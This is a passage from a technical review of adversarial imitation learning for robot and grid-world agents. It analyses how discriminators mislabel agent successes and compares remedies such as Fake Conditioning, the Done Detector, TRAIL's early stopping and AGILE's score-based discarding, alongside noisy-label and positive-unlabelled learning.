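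GAIL has other problems besides mislabelled successes. On PutNextLocal with the full set of demonstrations, Oracle Filtering reached 97.4%, while behavioural cloning reached 99.9%. Żołna and colleagues write that the filter solved every level with an eighth of the demonstrations, but they report only 93.1% for PutNextLocal with that many demonstrations.

### Pairing an episode with the wrong instruction

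Their practical method, Fake Conditioning, works because whether an episode succeeds depends on the instruction. Suppose the agent was told to go to the yellow key and did. Fake Conditioning keeps the episode but replaces the instruction with a different, randomly chosen one, such as going to the blue box. The episode now fails its instruction, so the negative label is correct. The swap happens only in the discriminator's training data, and the policy always acts on the real instruction. The replacement instructions come from the demonstrations and, optionally, from those the agent has received during training.

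The swap occasionally produces a success by accident. An agent that picks up a red box in front of it has also obeyed an instruction to pick up any box. If a fraction ε of the swapped pairs are successes, the formula for an ideal discriminator gives a success the score

D* = 1 / (1 + ε)

which is about 0.95 when ε is 5%. The value of ε depends on how much the instructions overlap, so it can stay small even when the agent succeeds every time. Under GAIL, α takes the place of ε and rises to 1.

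**Agent Fake Conditioning** swaps the instructions on the agent's own episodes and uses demonstrations with their real instructions as positives. Its weakness is that the discriminator may recognise a fake pair from the first frame. If the instruction mentions a blue box and the room has none, the discriminator can reject the pair whatever the agent does. The instruction always fits the room in real attempts, so a discriminator that relies on this clue may give a high reward to an agent that stands still.

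**Expert Fake Conditioning** makes its negatives by swapping the instructions on the demonstrations, and uses none of the agent's episodes. Training is then no longer adversarial, and the discriminator could be trained before the agent starts. But its training data contain none of the odd behaviour of an unskilled agent, so the policy may settle on behaviour that happens to score well.

Żołna and colleagues designed two more discriminators to cover these weaknesses. The Done Detector takes complete demonstrations as positives and unfinished pieces of the same demonstrations as negatives, all with their real instructions. The instruction fits the room in both classes, so the discriminator has to tell them apart by whether the task is finished. A demonstration cut off before its end is never a success, so the negative labels are correct too.

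The other addition, Blank Conditioning, trains a discriminator to distinguish agent episodes from demonstrations without seeing the instruction. It rewards the agent for behaving like the expert in general, which should discourage the odd behaviour that Expert Fake Conditioning cannot detect. But it uses every agent episode as a negative, so it again mislabels successes. With several discriminators, the policy receives the average of their rewards.

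The results on PutNextLocal separate the effects of these parts:

| Method | 1/64 | 1/8 | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Fake Conditioning | 91.4 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| with Done Detector | 98.2 | 99.6 | 99.3 |
| with Blank Conditioning | 59.4 | 98.9 | 99.5 |
| Expert Fake Conditioning | 91.0 | 97.9 | 53.1 |
| with Done Detector | 96.9 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| with Blank Conditioning | 37.6 | 83.3 | 78.5 |

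Expert Fake Conditioning alone fell to 53.1% with the full set, far below GAIL's 94.9%. Żołna and colleagues suggest that the agent exploited the discriminator's errors. Adding the Done Detector raised the figure to 99.6%, although its training data contain no agent episodes either. The exploited errors therefore probably concerned unfinished tasks more than unfamiliar behaviour. Blank Conditioning, which was intended to fix the problem, helped much less.

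Blank Conditioning also cut Agent Fake Conditioning from 91.4% to 59.4% with the smallest demonstration set. Harm from mislabelled successes would explain this drop, but so would an extra discriminator that memorises the few demonstrations.

Agent Fake Conditioning does not solve one problem from the previous section. All its positives come from the expert and all its negatives from the agent, so a difference in lighting would still be enough to separate them perfectly, even with every label correct. Expert Fake Conditioning avoids this by using the same episodes as both positives and negatives. The BabyAI results do not test this, because the agent there receives symbols describing each cell instead of camera images.

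Neither version works without alternative instructions, so for a single task, Żołna and colleagues propose training on a wider family of tasks that includes it. They trained an agent on GoToLocal and tested it on going to the red ball. With about 2,000 demonstrations, few of which involved a red ball, it succeeded 98.9% of the time. GAIL reached 78.5% with the same number of demonstrations, all involving a red ball. Someone has to think of the related tasks and demonstrate them, which is easy in a grid world but could be expensive with a real robot.

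### Why a method without the true reward beat the filter

With the smallest set on PutNextLocal, Agent Fake Conditioning and the Done Detector together reached 98.2%, while Oracle Filtering reached 66.7%. Oracle Filtering removes every mislabelled success but leaves other faults in place, so it is not an upper limit on performance. The discriminator can still memorise demonstrations or rely on spurious features, and the remaining failures may be so clumsy that it can recognise them without using the instruction.

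Fake Conditioning forces the discriminator to compare what happened with the instruction. As the agent improves, the swapped episodes become competent performances of the wrong task, so competence no longer separates them from the demonstrations. This comparison matters most on PutNextLocal, where the instruction names two objects and their order counts. The Done Detector adds information about finishing. On the two easier tasks, where there is less to learn about the instruction, the filter did slightly better with the smallest sets.

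When the agent nearly always succeeds, a shortage of failures to use as negatives could limit the filter. That cannot be the main reason for the result here, since an agent that succeeds 66.7% of the time still fails in a third of its episodes.

The experiments do not show how much each explanation contributes. The closest comparison is without the Done Detector, where Agent Fake Conditioning scored 91.4% and the filter scored 66.7%. No run combined the filter with the Done Detector to test whether correct labels plus information about finishing are enough.

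The size of the gap between Fake Conditioning and Oracle Filtering is also uncertain. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning (Student Abstract)* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020), a two-page version of the same work, reports 94.8% for Fake Conditioning and 84.2% for Oracle Filtering on PutNextLocal with the smallest set. That gap is about 11 points, compared with 25 in the longer paper. GAIL's score on GoToLocal at that size also differs, at 64.6% in the short version and 52.3% in the long one. In the longer paper, the variance between seeds is almost always below 0.2%, but that figure covers only solved tasks. Fake Conditioning scored higher in both versions, so the ranking on this task is more credible than either margin.

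### Letting the agent end its own episodes

All these BabyAI methods let the agent end an episode itself, which had a larger effect than the choice of negatives. BabyAI normally ends an episode when the agent completes the task, but that would reveal the true reward. Żołna and colleagues therefore added an action called Done to the end of every demonstration and let the agent use it to finish an episode. Without Done, each episode runs until a fixed step limit.

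In tests with Agent Fake Conditioning, the Done Detector and an eighth of the demonstrations, removing the Done action cut the success rate from 99.7% to 63.8% on GoToLocal, from 99.2% to 47.3% on PickupLoc and from 99.6% to 15.9% on PutNextLocal. Ordinary GAIL with the Done action did better than these reduced rates on all three tasks.

Żołna and colleagues attribute the gain to richer data, because shorter episodes allow more episodes in the same number of steps. Two other causes seem plausible, though the paper did not test either. A demonstration on PutNextLocal lasts about 12 steps on average, according to Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues. If the agent puts the objects together in 12 steps but has to continue to the limit, its reward arrives long after the actions that earned it. The extra steps also make its episode unlike any demonstration, so the discriminator can use length as a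 spurious feature.

A related experiment tested how the discriminator should treat unfinished episodes. GAIL usually scores single steps, so a direct adaptation would train on partial episodes from both the expert and the agent and label the expert's as positive. This lowered GAIL's success rate with the full sets from 98.7% to 93.6% on GoToLocal and from 94.9% to 85.0% on PutNextLocal. The first few steps of a demonstration look much like those of a failure, and the Done Detector avoids giving them conflicting labels by labelling both as negative.

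### Ending an episode when its score rises

Robot tasks often have no instruction to swap. Żołna and colleagues proposed actor early stopping for these tasks in 2019, as part of Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning (TRAIL). Their discriminator scores single camera frames, so an agent that lifts a block and holds it up produces a successful frame at every step until the episode ends. Early stopping restarts the episode before many of these frames accumulate.

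The rule ends an episode when, for ten steps in a row, the discriminator's score is above the median score of the episode so far. Demonstrations continue past that point, so frames that show the finished task are common among the positives and rare among the negatives.

For example, suppose 30% of the demonstration frames show the block in the air. The agent lifts the block after 60 steps of a 200-step episode and holds it there, so 70% of its frames also show the block in the air. An ideal discriminator gives such frames a score of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7), or 0.30. If the episode stops after ten successful steps, only 10 of the agent's 70 frames (14%) are successes, and the score rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.14), or 0.68. Early stopping keeps α low for a skilled agent, but it does not remove mislabelled successes.

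Żołna and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm with three tasks: lifting a red cube, putting it in a box and stacking it on a blue cube. People controlled the arm by hand to provide 100 demonstrations of each task. The researchers compared stopping after a fixed limit of 50 steps, stopping on the discriminator's score and stopping on the true reward. Stopping on the true reward clearly worked best and served as an upper bound. Stopping on the discriminator's score still reached human performance on all three tasks. A fixed limit could work very well when tuned, but the same limit did not suit every task.

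On the stacking task, Żołna and colleagues also trained an agent on the true reward, which is 1 when the cubes are stacked and 0 otherwise. That agent failed, while the agent with early stopping and a learned reward succeeded. They attribute the difference to the learned reward's feedback at intermediate steps.

Early stopping depends on the score it is meant to protect, so it helps only when that score rises late in the episode and for the right reason. If the discriminator gives high scores for reasons unrelated to the task, episodes end at the wrong moments. The rule also compares each score with the median so far in the episode, so a rise can trigger it even when every score is low. If the score climbed steadily as the gripper approached the cube, each step would exceed that median and the episode could end before the agent touched anything.

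On another arm, the Sawyer, early stopping on the discriminator's score earned about 165 of a possible 200 with one block in the scene. When Żołna and colleagues added two distracting blocks, it earned about 30. The discriminator could recognise a demonstration by the blocks' starting positions, and there were only 100 of these to memorise.

### Making the discriminator ignore the opening frames

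TRAIL adds a constraint against such clues. In the first few frames of an episode, neither the expert nor the agent has done anything yet, so any difference between them must be irrelevant to performance. TRAIL collects the first ten frames of every episode into a constraint set, on which the discriminator should do no better than chance:

accuracy on the constraint set ≤ ½

Training enforces this with a penalty added to the normal objective on ordinary frames. Whenever the discriminator's accuracy on a batch from the constraint set is one half or more, training also applies the reversed objective to that batch, which pushes the discriminator to stop relying on the features it used to tell those frames apart. Frames from a robot moving at random can also serve as the constraint set, and they worked about equally well in one comparison.

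With the distracting blocks, the constraint raised the agent's reward from about 30 to about 180, but this also required randomly changing the images' brightness, contrast and framing during training. Without those changes, the full method earned only about 10.

To check for memorisation, Żołna and colleagues collected 25 more demonstrations and kept them out of training. With early stopping alone, the discriminator gave almost the maximum score to the demonstrations it had trained on and about 0.25 to the new ones. An agent that performed exactly like the human operators would therefore have received very little reward. With the constraint, the average scores for the two sets were almost identical.

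They also tested the discriminator's internal features by randomly splitting the demonstrations in half and training a small classifier on those features to predict which half each demonstration belonged to. Because the split was random, accuracy on this task indicates memorised detail. Accuracy was lower with the constraint.

The constraint covers only the differences that appear in its set. If a human operator opens the gripper in a distinctive way at the end of each demonstration, the opening frames do not show this, so the discriminator can still use it. Extending the set too far into the episode is also a problem, because the set begins to include useful behaviour. Performance held up with 1 to 20 opening frames and declined gradually beyond that.

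Żołna and colleagues argue that a constraint set will always help if it captures at least some irrelevant features. In their own results, however, the full method earned about 155 with a single block and augmented images, while early stopping alone earned about 165. The difference is small, but there is no sign of a benefit where there was little irrelevant variation to remove.

### Negatives made from successes in recent robot reward models

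Researchers have again used swapped instructions and shortened demonstrations, now on a larger scale, for vision-language reward models, which score a video for progress on a written task. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) started from a collection of robot videos that were nearly all successes. For each video, language models proposed other instructions that the same actions would fulfil only partly or not at all. Lee and colleagues also cut videos off at set points to create unfinished attempts.

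Their swaps are chosen more carefully than random ones. Many of the new instructions refer to objects that are in the video, so the pair is not recognisable as a mismatch from the first frame. Another model scores each pair on a five-point scale and rejects it if the score does not fit, which should remove most accidental successes.

Lee and colleagues measured the average error of a four-billion-parameter reward model on that scale. It was 0.845 with both kinds of negatives, 1.075 without the shortened videos and 1.450 without either. However, most of the test came from the same procedure as the artificial negatives, with people checking the labels. On the real robot attempts in the test, the three errors were 0.806, 0.813 and 0.797, so the artificial negatives made almost no difference. All three versions had trained on other real attempts from the same source, so the artificial negatives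 may have had little to add.

These reward models stay fixed while the agent learns, so the agent's successes never become negatives. But the models also cannot learn from the agent's new mistakes, a limitation shared with Expert Fake Conditioning. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, found that three leading robot reward models gave too much reward to unsafe handling, poor execution and shortcuts that only appeared to complete the task. The researchers attribute these false positives to the shortage of recorded failures, and found that including even a modest amount of real bad behaviour in the training data reduced them.

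Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, argue that edited videos of successes miss the plausible failures that robots produce. They adapted an existing reward model with failures from four sources: a person guiding the arm through a mistake, the policy's own attempts, a person doing the task wrongly by hand, and a simulator replaying a successful demonstration with a fault such as letting go too early. They then trained a real robot on three tasks, with a reward that combined the model's score and a person's verdict on success. The robot succeeded 40% of the time on average with the unadapted model, and between 60% and 73.3% with the adapted ones. The comparison did not include edited videos, so it is evidence that realistic failures help, but it doesn't show that edited ones are worse.

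One of their cases, a cup-stacking task, resembles the first-frame problem. The unadapted model gave a score of about 0.5 before any cup had moved, because some cups were already stacked. Training on that reward cut the robot's success rate from 45% to 5%.

More data did not always improve the reward model. On a test of how well it ranked attempts, adapting it with ten of the policy's own attempts per task helped as much as using five hand-guided recordings (four mistakes and one success). Using twenty attempts made it worse than no adaptation. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues could not tell whether the extra data or the longer training that came with it was responsible. Wrong labels are an unlikely cause because a person had scored every attempt.

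## Discarding the agent's highest-scoring samples

Oracle Filtering needs the true reward to find the agent's successes, and Fake Conditioning needs alternative instructions. Bahdanau and colleagues had already proposed a method in 2018 that needs neither, called AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples). It leaves the agent samples with the highest discriminator scores out of the negatives, on the assumption that they are probably successes. This requires choosing what fraction to leave out, and the right fraction changes as the agent improves.

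### How AGILE chooses its negatives

AGILE's discriminator takes an instruction and a picture of a scene. Its positive examples are instructions paired with scenes that satisfy them. These pictures show only the finished result, so the discriminator learns what the agent should achieve but not how to achieve it. The negatives come from a replay buffer of 100,000 scenes that the agent has produced, each paired with the instruction the agent was following. At every step, the agent earns a reward if the discriminator's output, D, exceeds one half and nothing otherwise.

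Each update of the discriminator works as follows:

1. The system draws a batch of positives, and a larger batch of agent samples from the buffer.
2. The current discriminator scores the agent samples, and the system ranks them by score.
3. The system discards the top 1 − ρ of them.
4. The discriminator takes a gradient step on the positives and the remaining agent samples, with the usual cross-entropy loss.

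The anticipated negative rate ρ is the fraction of agent samples kept as negatives, so ρ = 1 discards none. The discarded samples are left out of that update and are not relabelled as positives. The policy still receives reward for reaching those scenes.

Bahdanau and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that ρ = 1 clearly stopped the reward model from learning properly. They also warn that a very small ρ may remove the most informative negatives, and recommend tuning ρ for each task.

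The paper's pseudocode draws the wrong number of agent samples unless ρ = 0.5. For a batch size BS, it draws BS/(2(1 − ρ)) samples and discards the top-scoring fraction 1 − ρ, which leaves ρ·BS/(2(1 − ρ)) samples rather than the stated BS/2. Drawing BS/(2ρ) samples would leave BS/2. With the paper's batch size of 256 and ρ = 0.25, the pseudocode draws about 171 samples and keeps 43, instead of drawing 512 and keeping 128. The 128 positives would then outnumber the negatives three to one, which raises every score and makes the reward more lenient. At ρ = 0.75, the negatives would outnumber the positives three to one.

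### Results in the grid world

The main test, GridLU-Relations, takes place on a five-by-five grid with coloured circles, triangles and squares. The agent can move, pick up a block and put it down elsewhere. An instruction might ask for a red circle north of a blue square, or for the agent to stand west of a triangle. There are 990 instructions. Bahdanau and colleagues defined "north of" as the cell immediately above, and the discriminator had to learn this from the example scenes.

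Bahdanau and colleagues trained each agent for 500 million steps, in episodes of 30 steps, and averaged the results over five runs. An episode counted as a success if its final scene satisfied the instruction. With ρ = 25%, AGILE reached a success rate of 99.5% and learned more easily than an agent trained by the same algorithm on the true reward. A third agent, which had the true reward and the extra task of predicting it, reached 99.9%. When they kept 10% of the instructions out of training, AGILE did as well on those as on the rest.

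With larger values of ρ, the agent learned faster at first, but its success rate began to deteriorate after 100 to 200 million steps. With ρ = 25%, the success rate stayed stable. The reward model's accuracy followed the same pattern, peaking at 99.5% with ρ = 25%.

Even with the filter, the agent needed a large set of examples. It reached about 60% with 8,000 example scenes and required about 130,000 for its best performance.

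These results show that discarding more samples kept training stable. Bahdanau and colleagues did not report how many of the discarded samples were successes, and they did not compare their rule with a filter that uses the true reward. Żołna and colleagues, who later built such a filter, mentioned AGILE's rule as a heuristic but did not test it.

### What a fixed fraction leaves among the negatives

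Suppose the discriminator ranks every success above every failure. If the success share α is no more than 1 − ρ, the rule removes every success. If α is larger, the successes that remain make up this share of the kept negatives:

max(0, α − (1 − ρ)) / ρ

If α is smaller than 1 − ρ, the rule discards all the successes and a fraction (1 − ρ − α)/(1 − α) of the failures. The table shows both effects.

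| Success share α | Successes among kept negatives, ρ = 0.5 | Same, ρ = 0.25 | Failures discarded, ρ = 0.5 | Same, ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 44% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 80% | 60% | 0% | 0% |

No single value of ρ suits a whole training run. A value low enough for a skilled agent discards most of an unskilled agent's failures. If the agent always succeeds, every sample kept as a negative is a success, whatever the value of ρ.

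A small ρ postpones the problem but makes it grow faster once it starts. Above α = 1 − ρ, each percentage point of success adds 1/ρ points to the share of successes among the negatives. At ρ = 0.25, that share rises from 0% to 80% as α rises from 0.75 to 0.95. An agent that has trained stably for a long time could therefore become unstable after a modest improvement in its success rate.

A real discriminator also ranks samples imperfectly, and the successes left among the negatives tend to be those least like the demonstrations, because they score lowest. In the earlier block example, only 10% of the demonstrations put the red block on the right, but 80 of the agent's 100 pictures do, alongside 10 with red on the left and 10 failures. With ρ = 0.25, the rule discards all 10 pictures with red on the left and 65 of those with red on the right. The 25 kept negatives are 15 successes with red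 on the right and 10 failures. An ideal discriminator trained on them gives red on the right a score of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.6), or 0.14, compared with 0.11 without the filter. The agent's usual way of succeeding still gets no reward, and its score would rise above one half only if ρ were below about 0.11.

AGILE also ranks samples from all instructions together. If the discriminator tends to give higher scores on one instruction than on another, near misses on the first can outrank successes on the second. The rule then discards the near misses and labels the successes as negative.

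### Why 25% may have suited this task

Keeping only a quarter of the samples may suit the way AGILE collects them, though it seems extreme. Bahdanau and colleagues do not report α, so the explanation below is inferred from the task's design.

In AGILE, the agent receives a reward at every step in which the scene satisfies the instruction, so an agent that reaches the goal early maximizes its reward by leaving the scene unchanged until the episode ends. Each of those steps adds another successful scene to the buffer.

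The layout allows a rough estimate of α. Two random cells on a five-by-five grid are 3.2 steps apart on average. Fetching a block, carrying it to its place and putting it down should therefore take about eight steps, leaving about 72% of the episode at the goal. Walking to a block takes about three steps, leaving about 89%. Roughly a quarter of the training instructions asked the agent to walk to a block, so a skilled agent's α would be about 0.76. By the formula above, successes would then make up about 4% of the kept negatives at ρ = 0.25 and about 52% at ρ = 0.5.

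If this estimate is right, 25% worked because it matched the episode length and grid size. Doubling the episode length would raise the same agent's α to about 0.88, and successes would return to the negatives, making up about 52% of them. If episodes ended as soon as the agent reached the goal, α would be so low that the rule would discard mostly failures. The value therefore can't be carried over to another task, which supports the advice to tune it each time.

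Tuning ρ usually means training several agents and comparing their success rates, but the method was meant to avoid measuring success. In GridLU-Relations, Bahdanau and colleagues had a program that could check every scene. A user without one would have to judge the agents by eye or rely on the learned reward. The class prior η in Xu and Denil's method is a similar guess about how often the agent succeeds.

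### Near misses and failures that nobody corrects

The rule discards the failures with the highest scores, whereas discarding failures at random would do little harm. Early in GridLU-Relations, the discarded failures probably include scenes where the red circle is two cells above the blue square, or diagonally above it. The example scenes show only correct placements, so to learn that "north of" means immediately above, the discriminator needs negatives in which the circle is almost in the right place. The rule discards these negatives first, which may be why larger values of ρ gave faster learning at the start.

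A worse problem is that the discriminator's own scores determine which samples it trains on. If it wrongly gives a high score to some kind of failure, the rule discards those samples as probable successes, so no negative label pushes their score down. Meanwhile, the policy earns a reward for them and produces more. Such a failure is called an exploit here.

GAIL corrects exploits because it labels everything the agent does as negative. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training robots, includes a method called VICE that does this deliberately. VICE adds every state the policy visits to a success classifier's negative examples and retrains the classifier after each round, so an exploit's score falls as the agent uses it.

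AGILE's rule starts correcting an exploit only when the exploit's samples no longer all fit in the discarded fraction. At ρ = 0.25, an exploit with the highest scores could occupy almost three quarters of the buffer without any of its samples serving as negatives. If real successes score higher and make up 30% of the samples, the exploit can still occupy up to 45% of the buffer. In practice, the limit is not quite exact because the share of exploits varies between random batches.

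An exploit does not have to persist, however. The discriminator may learn from other failures that share some feature with the exploit, and lower its score for both. Something like this must have happened in GridLU-Relations, where the false positive rate was between 20% and 50% during the first 20 million steps, depending on ρ, yet with ρ = 25% the reward model later became almost perfectly accurate. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that the early false positives helped by giving the agent easier goals before the reward became strict. The grid has few objects and simple rules, which probably makes this kind of generalisation easier than with camera images.

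The results on their other task, GridLU-Arrangements, are less reassuring. The agent has to arrange blocks into shapes, and the researchers judged 200 final scenes by hand. The agent succeeded in 92% of episodes with four blocks but only 24% of those with eight, for an average of 58%. The researchers attribute the failures to the extra blocks getting in the way, but discarding near misses could also have contributed. They kept most settings from the first task, and if ρ was still 25%, the rule discarded 75% of the samples, although far fewer were successes.

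They also ran training ten times and evaluated the agent that earned the most learned reward. An agent that has found an exploit also earns a high learned reward, so this measure cannot reveal whether ρ is too small.

### The puzzle of the growing false positives

The errors that Bahdanau and colleagues recorded do not seem to match their explanation for the deterioration, which is that the negatives included successes. Training the discriminator to give successes low scores should produce missed rewards, yet these stayed below 3% of rewards. Instead, false positives increased when ρ was "insufficiently small" (too large), so the runs that kept the most successes as negatives went wrong by rewarding failures.

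The literal wording fits the researchers' other results. They report that the reward model's accuracy fell at larger values of ρ, and with so few missed rewards, any sizeable drop must come from false positives. A reader might suspect that they meant ρ was too small, because growing false positives would then be easy to explain as exploits that the rule protects.

The experiments may also have used ρ as the fraction discarded, though this seems unlikely. The pseudocode's formula for the number of samples to draw would be correct under that meaning, and a larger ρ would then discard more samples and leave more exploits uncorrected. However, the paper consistently defines ρ as the fraction kept, including in the pseudocode's next step. The reward model also learned faster at first with larger values, as expected from keeping more near misses. Only the original code could rule this possibility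 out.

A better explanation may be that the errors were measured on scenes the agent itself produced. Suppose the discriminator stops rewarding red on the right. The agent misses rewards at first, but it soon tries something else and those errors disappear from the count. It settles on whatever the discriminator does reward, including failures. Missed rewards can therefore cause the deterioration even if they are rare at any given moment.

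Mislabelled successes could also produce false positives directly. They push the discriminator towards irrelevant features of the example scenes, so a failure that has those features can score above one half. An ideal discriminator would give zero to any scene that never appears among the examples, but a trained network has to generalise from limited data and can make this error.

The 3% figure is also hard to interpret. An appendix plots both kinds of error as percentages during training without defining the denominator. If missed rewards made up 3% of all scenes when only 5% of scenes were successes, the reward model would be missing more than half of the successes. Late in training, when successes are common, the same 3% would be a small share of them.

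Mislabelled successes remain the most likely cause of the deterioration. Raising ρ keeps more near misses and more successes among the negatives. More near misses should make the reward model more accurate, so they are probably not why it got worse. It is uncertain how the mislabelled successes led to false positives. A program could check every scene, so recording how many of the kept negatives were successes would have done much to settle the question.

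### The same rule in training with noisy labels

A negative's loss, −log(1 − D), rises with D, so AGILE discards the negatives with the highest loss. Researchers who train classifiers on noisy labels use almost the same rule, called small-loss selection. It assumes that the examples the current model fits worst are the most likely to have wrong labels.

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, deliberately mislabelled some images in standard datasets and trained on the low-loss examples. They also varied the fraction of examples discarded. The table gives the accuracy on handwritten digits, in per cent, with the discarded fraction expressed as a multiple of the true fraction of wrong labels.

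| Wrong labels | 0.5 × | 0.75 × | 1 × | 1.25 × | 1.5 × |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45%, each digit confused with one other | 66.7 | 77.9 | 87.6 | 97.9 | 69.5 |
| 50%, spread over all digits | 75.9 | 82.0 | 91.3 | 98.6 | 79.4 |
| 20%, spread over all digits | 94.9 | 96.3 | 97.3 | 98.9 | 99.4 |

Discarding slightly more than the true fraction worked best when many labels were wrong, probably because the ranking is imperfect and some wrong labels fall below the cutoff. Discarding much more was very harmful. A bad guess at this fraction did far less harm when only 20% of the labels were wrong. If AGILE behaves similarly, ρ matters most for a skilled agent, and its best value is somewhat below 1 − α.

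Han and colleagues were also concerned that when a model selects its own training data, its selection errors feed back into it and accumulate. Their method trains two networks from different starting points, and each selects the examples that the other trains on. With 45% wrong labels, this reached 87.6% accuracy on the digits and 72.6% on small colour photographs, compared with 80.9% and 58.1% for a method with a single network that selects its own examples.

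Two discriminators could also select each other's negatives in AGILE, though exploits would be harder to handle than random wrong labels. Because the policy searches for scenes that earn a reward, a reward that depends on both discriminators will tend to lead the policy to scenes that fool both. Neither discriminator would then keep those scenes as negatives.

The comparison also calls for caution because small-loss selection relies on neural networks tending to learn patterns that hold across most of the data before they memorise exceptions. This works when wrong labels are scattered exceptions, but in adversarial reward learning all the agent's successes are mislabelled, so for a skilled agent the wrong labels form a pattern of their own. *Regularly Truncated M-estimators for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) points out that the fraction of wrong labels is hard to estimate when a label's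 chance of being wrong depends on the example, as it does here.

Losing near misses is similar to losing hard but correctly labelled examples when learning with noisy labels. *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) notes that such examples have high losses but help a classifier generalise. Its selection rule gives a bonus to examples it has rarely selected, to make them more likely to be used again. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) tracks how the model's confidence in each label changes over time, which can distinguish a hard example from a wrong label. Both methods rely on evaluating the same example repeatedly, and they would have less history to use in AGILE because its buffer keeps replacing its samples.

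### A fixed fraction on fixed data

Discarding a fixed fraction is easier to justify when the share of successes does not change. In *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples*, Yan, Schwing and Wang (2023) use score-based discarding to learn from a fixed collection of recorded trajectories, a few of them from an expert. They first train a discriminator that treats the recordings as unlabelled, then average its scores over each trajectory. They use the lowest-scoring 80% of trajectories as "safe" negatives to train a second discriminator, whose scores determine how strongly the policy copies each action.

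In tests on simulated walking robots, expert recordings made up less than 5% of the collection, so discarding 20% left a wide margin for error. Performance changed little with the fraction kept, but fell when it was only 30%. The researchers attribute the generally small effect to the low number of expert recordings and a limit on how sharply the discriminator's output can change.

Averaging over a trajectory also makes the ranking more reliable than scoring single states. Yan and colleagues do not use the top scores to pick extra positives, because an irrelevant recording is likely to score low throughout, whereas a useful one may contain only a short relevant part.

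No policy uses the discriminator's scores while the discriminator trains, so a ranking error cannot lead to more samples of the same kind. This avoids AGILE's two main difficulties, the rising α and the growing exploit, but only because the agent produces no new data.

### Changing the fraction during training

AGILE keeps ρ constant within a run, although in its experiments large values worked better at the start and small ones later. Gradually lowering ρ from near 1 to near 0.25 might combine a fast start with stable training, but Bahdanau and colleagues did not try this.

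Schedules of this kind are common in work on noisy labels. Han and colleagues start by keeping every sample, then increase the discarded fraction linearly over the first 10 passes through the data until it reaches the assumed fraction of wrong labels. *Step-E* (2025) keeps every sample during a warm-up period, then raises the discarded fraction steadily for the rest of training. On a set of photographs with human labelling errors, it capped the discarded fraction at the measured error rate plus five percentage points, or at 50% if that was lower.

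The reason for the ramp is different there. The fraction of wrong labels stays the same, and the schedule only has to take effect before the network memorises them. In reward learning, the fraction of wrong labels rises at a speed that depends on the agent. A schedule based only on training time will discard too few samples if the agent learns faster than expected. If the agent stalls or gets worse, the schedule will discard failures that the reward model needs in order to recover.

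*Searching to Exploit Memorization Effect in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2019) automates the choice of schedule. In its experiments, random schedules were only slightly better than training on all the data, so the schedule's shape matters. The method trains the classifier under many candidate schedules and favours those that give a low loss on a validation set with correct labels. For an agent, each candidate would require a full run of reinforcement learning, and the validation set would need scenes that someone had reliably marked as successes or failures.

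Other methods set the fraction from the current batch. *Adaptive Sample Selection for Robust Learning under Label Noise* (Patel and Sastry, 2021) derives the cut-off from the batch's statistics and needs no estimate of how many labels are wrong. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) trains two networks and discards more of a batch when their predictions disagree more often, up to a maximum. But disagreement may be a poor guide to α. Two good discriminators would agree that a clear success is a success, so this method might discard few samples from a batch full of successes.

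The closest match to what AGILE needs comes from positive-unlabelled learning. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, use the same discarding rule but re-estimate the fraction before every pass through the data. They set aside some positives and some unlabelled samples, choose a score threshold c and calculate

estimated α = (share of unlabelled samples above c) / (share of positives above c)

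If 30% of the agent's samples and 60% of the demonstrations score above a threshold c, the estimated fraction of successes among the agent's samples is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. This assumes that only successes score above c and that the agent's successes score like the demonstrations, so the samples above c make up 60% of the agent's successes. The method picks the c that gives the lowest upper confidence limit for this ratio, then discards the estimated fraction of the agent's samples, starting with the highest-scoring.

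On photographs split into two groups, with half of the unlabelled ones positive, a standard image network trained this way classified 82.7% correctly. The estimated fraction of positives was off by 0.026, and discarding the true fraction instead gave 82.3%. Labelling every unlabelled photograph as negative gave 76.9%, even when Garg and colleagues used correct labels to pick the best point to stop training. The estimate depends on the quality of the classifier. With a simpler network on the same photographs, it was off by 0.225, and accuracy was 64.2%, against 66.9% with the true fraction.

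Early in training, the estimate is often close to 1, so using it would discard almost every unlabelled sample. Garg and colleagues therefore begin with 100 passes in which all unlabelled samples count as negatives. AGILE could start in a similar way, because an untrained agent rarely succeeds and few successes would be mislabelled.

The method's tests used fixed datasets, where α stays the same and no agent is learning to raise the scores. An exploit would break the assumption that only successes score above c. If α is 0.5 and a further 20% of the agent's samples are failures that score above c, the estimate becomes (0.3 + 0.2)/0.6, or 0.83. The rule then discards more samples just when the reward model most needs correcting. Successes unlike any demonstration cause the opposite error. They score below c, so the estimate is too low and more of them stay among the negatives.

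A small number of human labels would help with both errors. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) combines VICE with requests for labels on a few dozen of the states a robot visits. With AGILE, a person could label a random selection of the discarded samples. If 40 of 100 were failures, the true failure rate among the discarded samples would probably be between 30% and 50%, which is precise enough to show that ρ is too small or that the agent has found an exploit. The person could then return those 40 to the discriminator as negatives.

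## How to train a classifier from positives and unlabelled data

AGILE has to pick out individual agent samples to discard. Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning instead keeps every sample and subtracts the hidden positives' average contribution from the training loss.

Medical records are a typical source of positive and unlabelled data. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, point out that records usually list the diseases a patient has, but not the ones the patient doesn't have. Diabetes often goes undiagnosed, so a person without a diagnosis may or may not have it. A hospital that wants to predict diabetes from age, fatigue and blurred vision therefore has some known positives and many unlabelled patients. If it labels everyone without a diagnosis as healthy, it trains its classifier to reject people who have the disease, much as GAIL trains its discriminator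 to reject the agent's successes.

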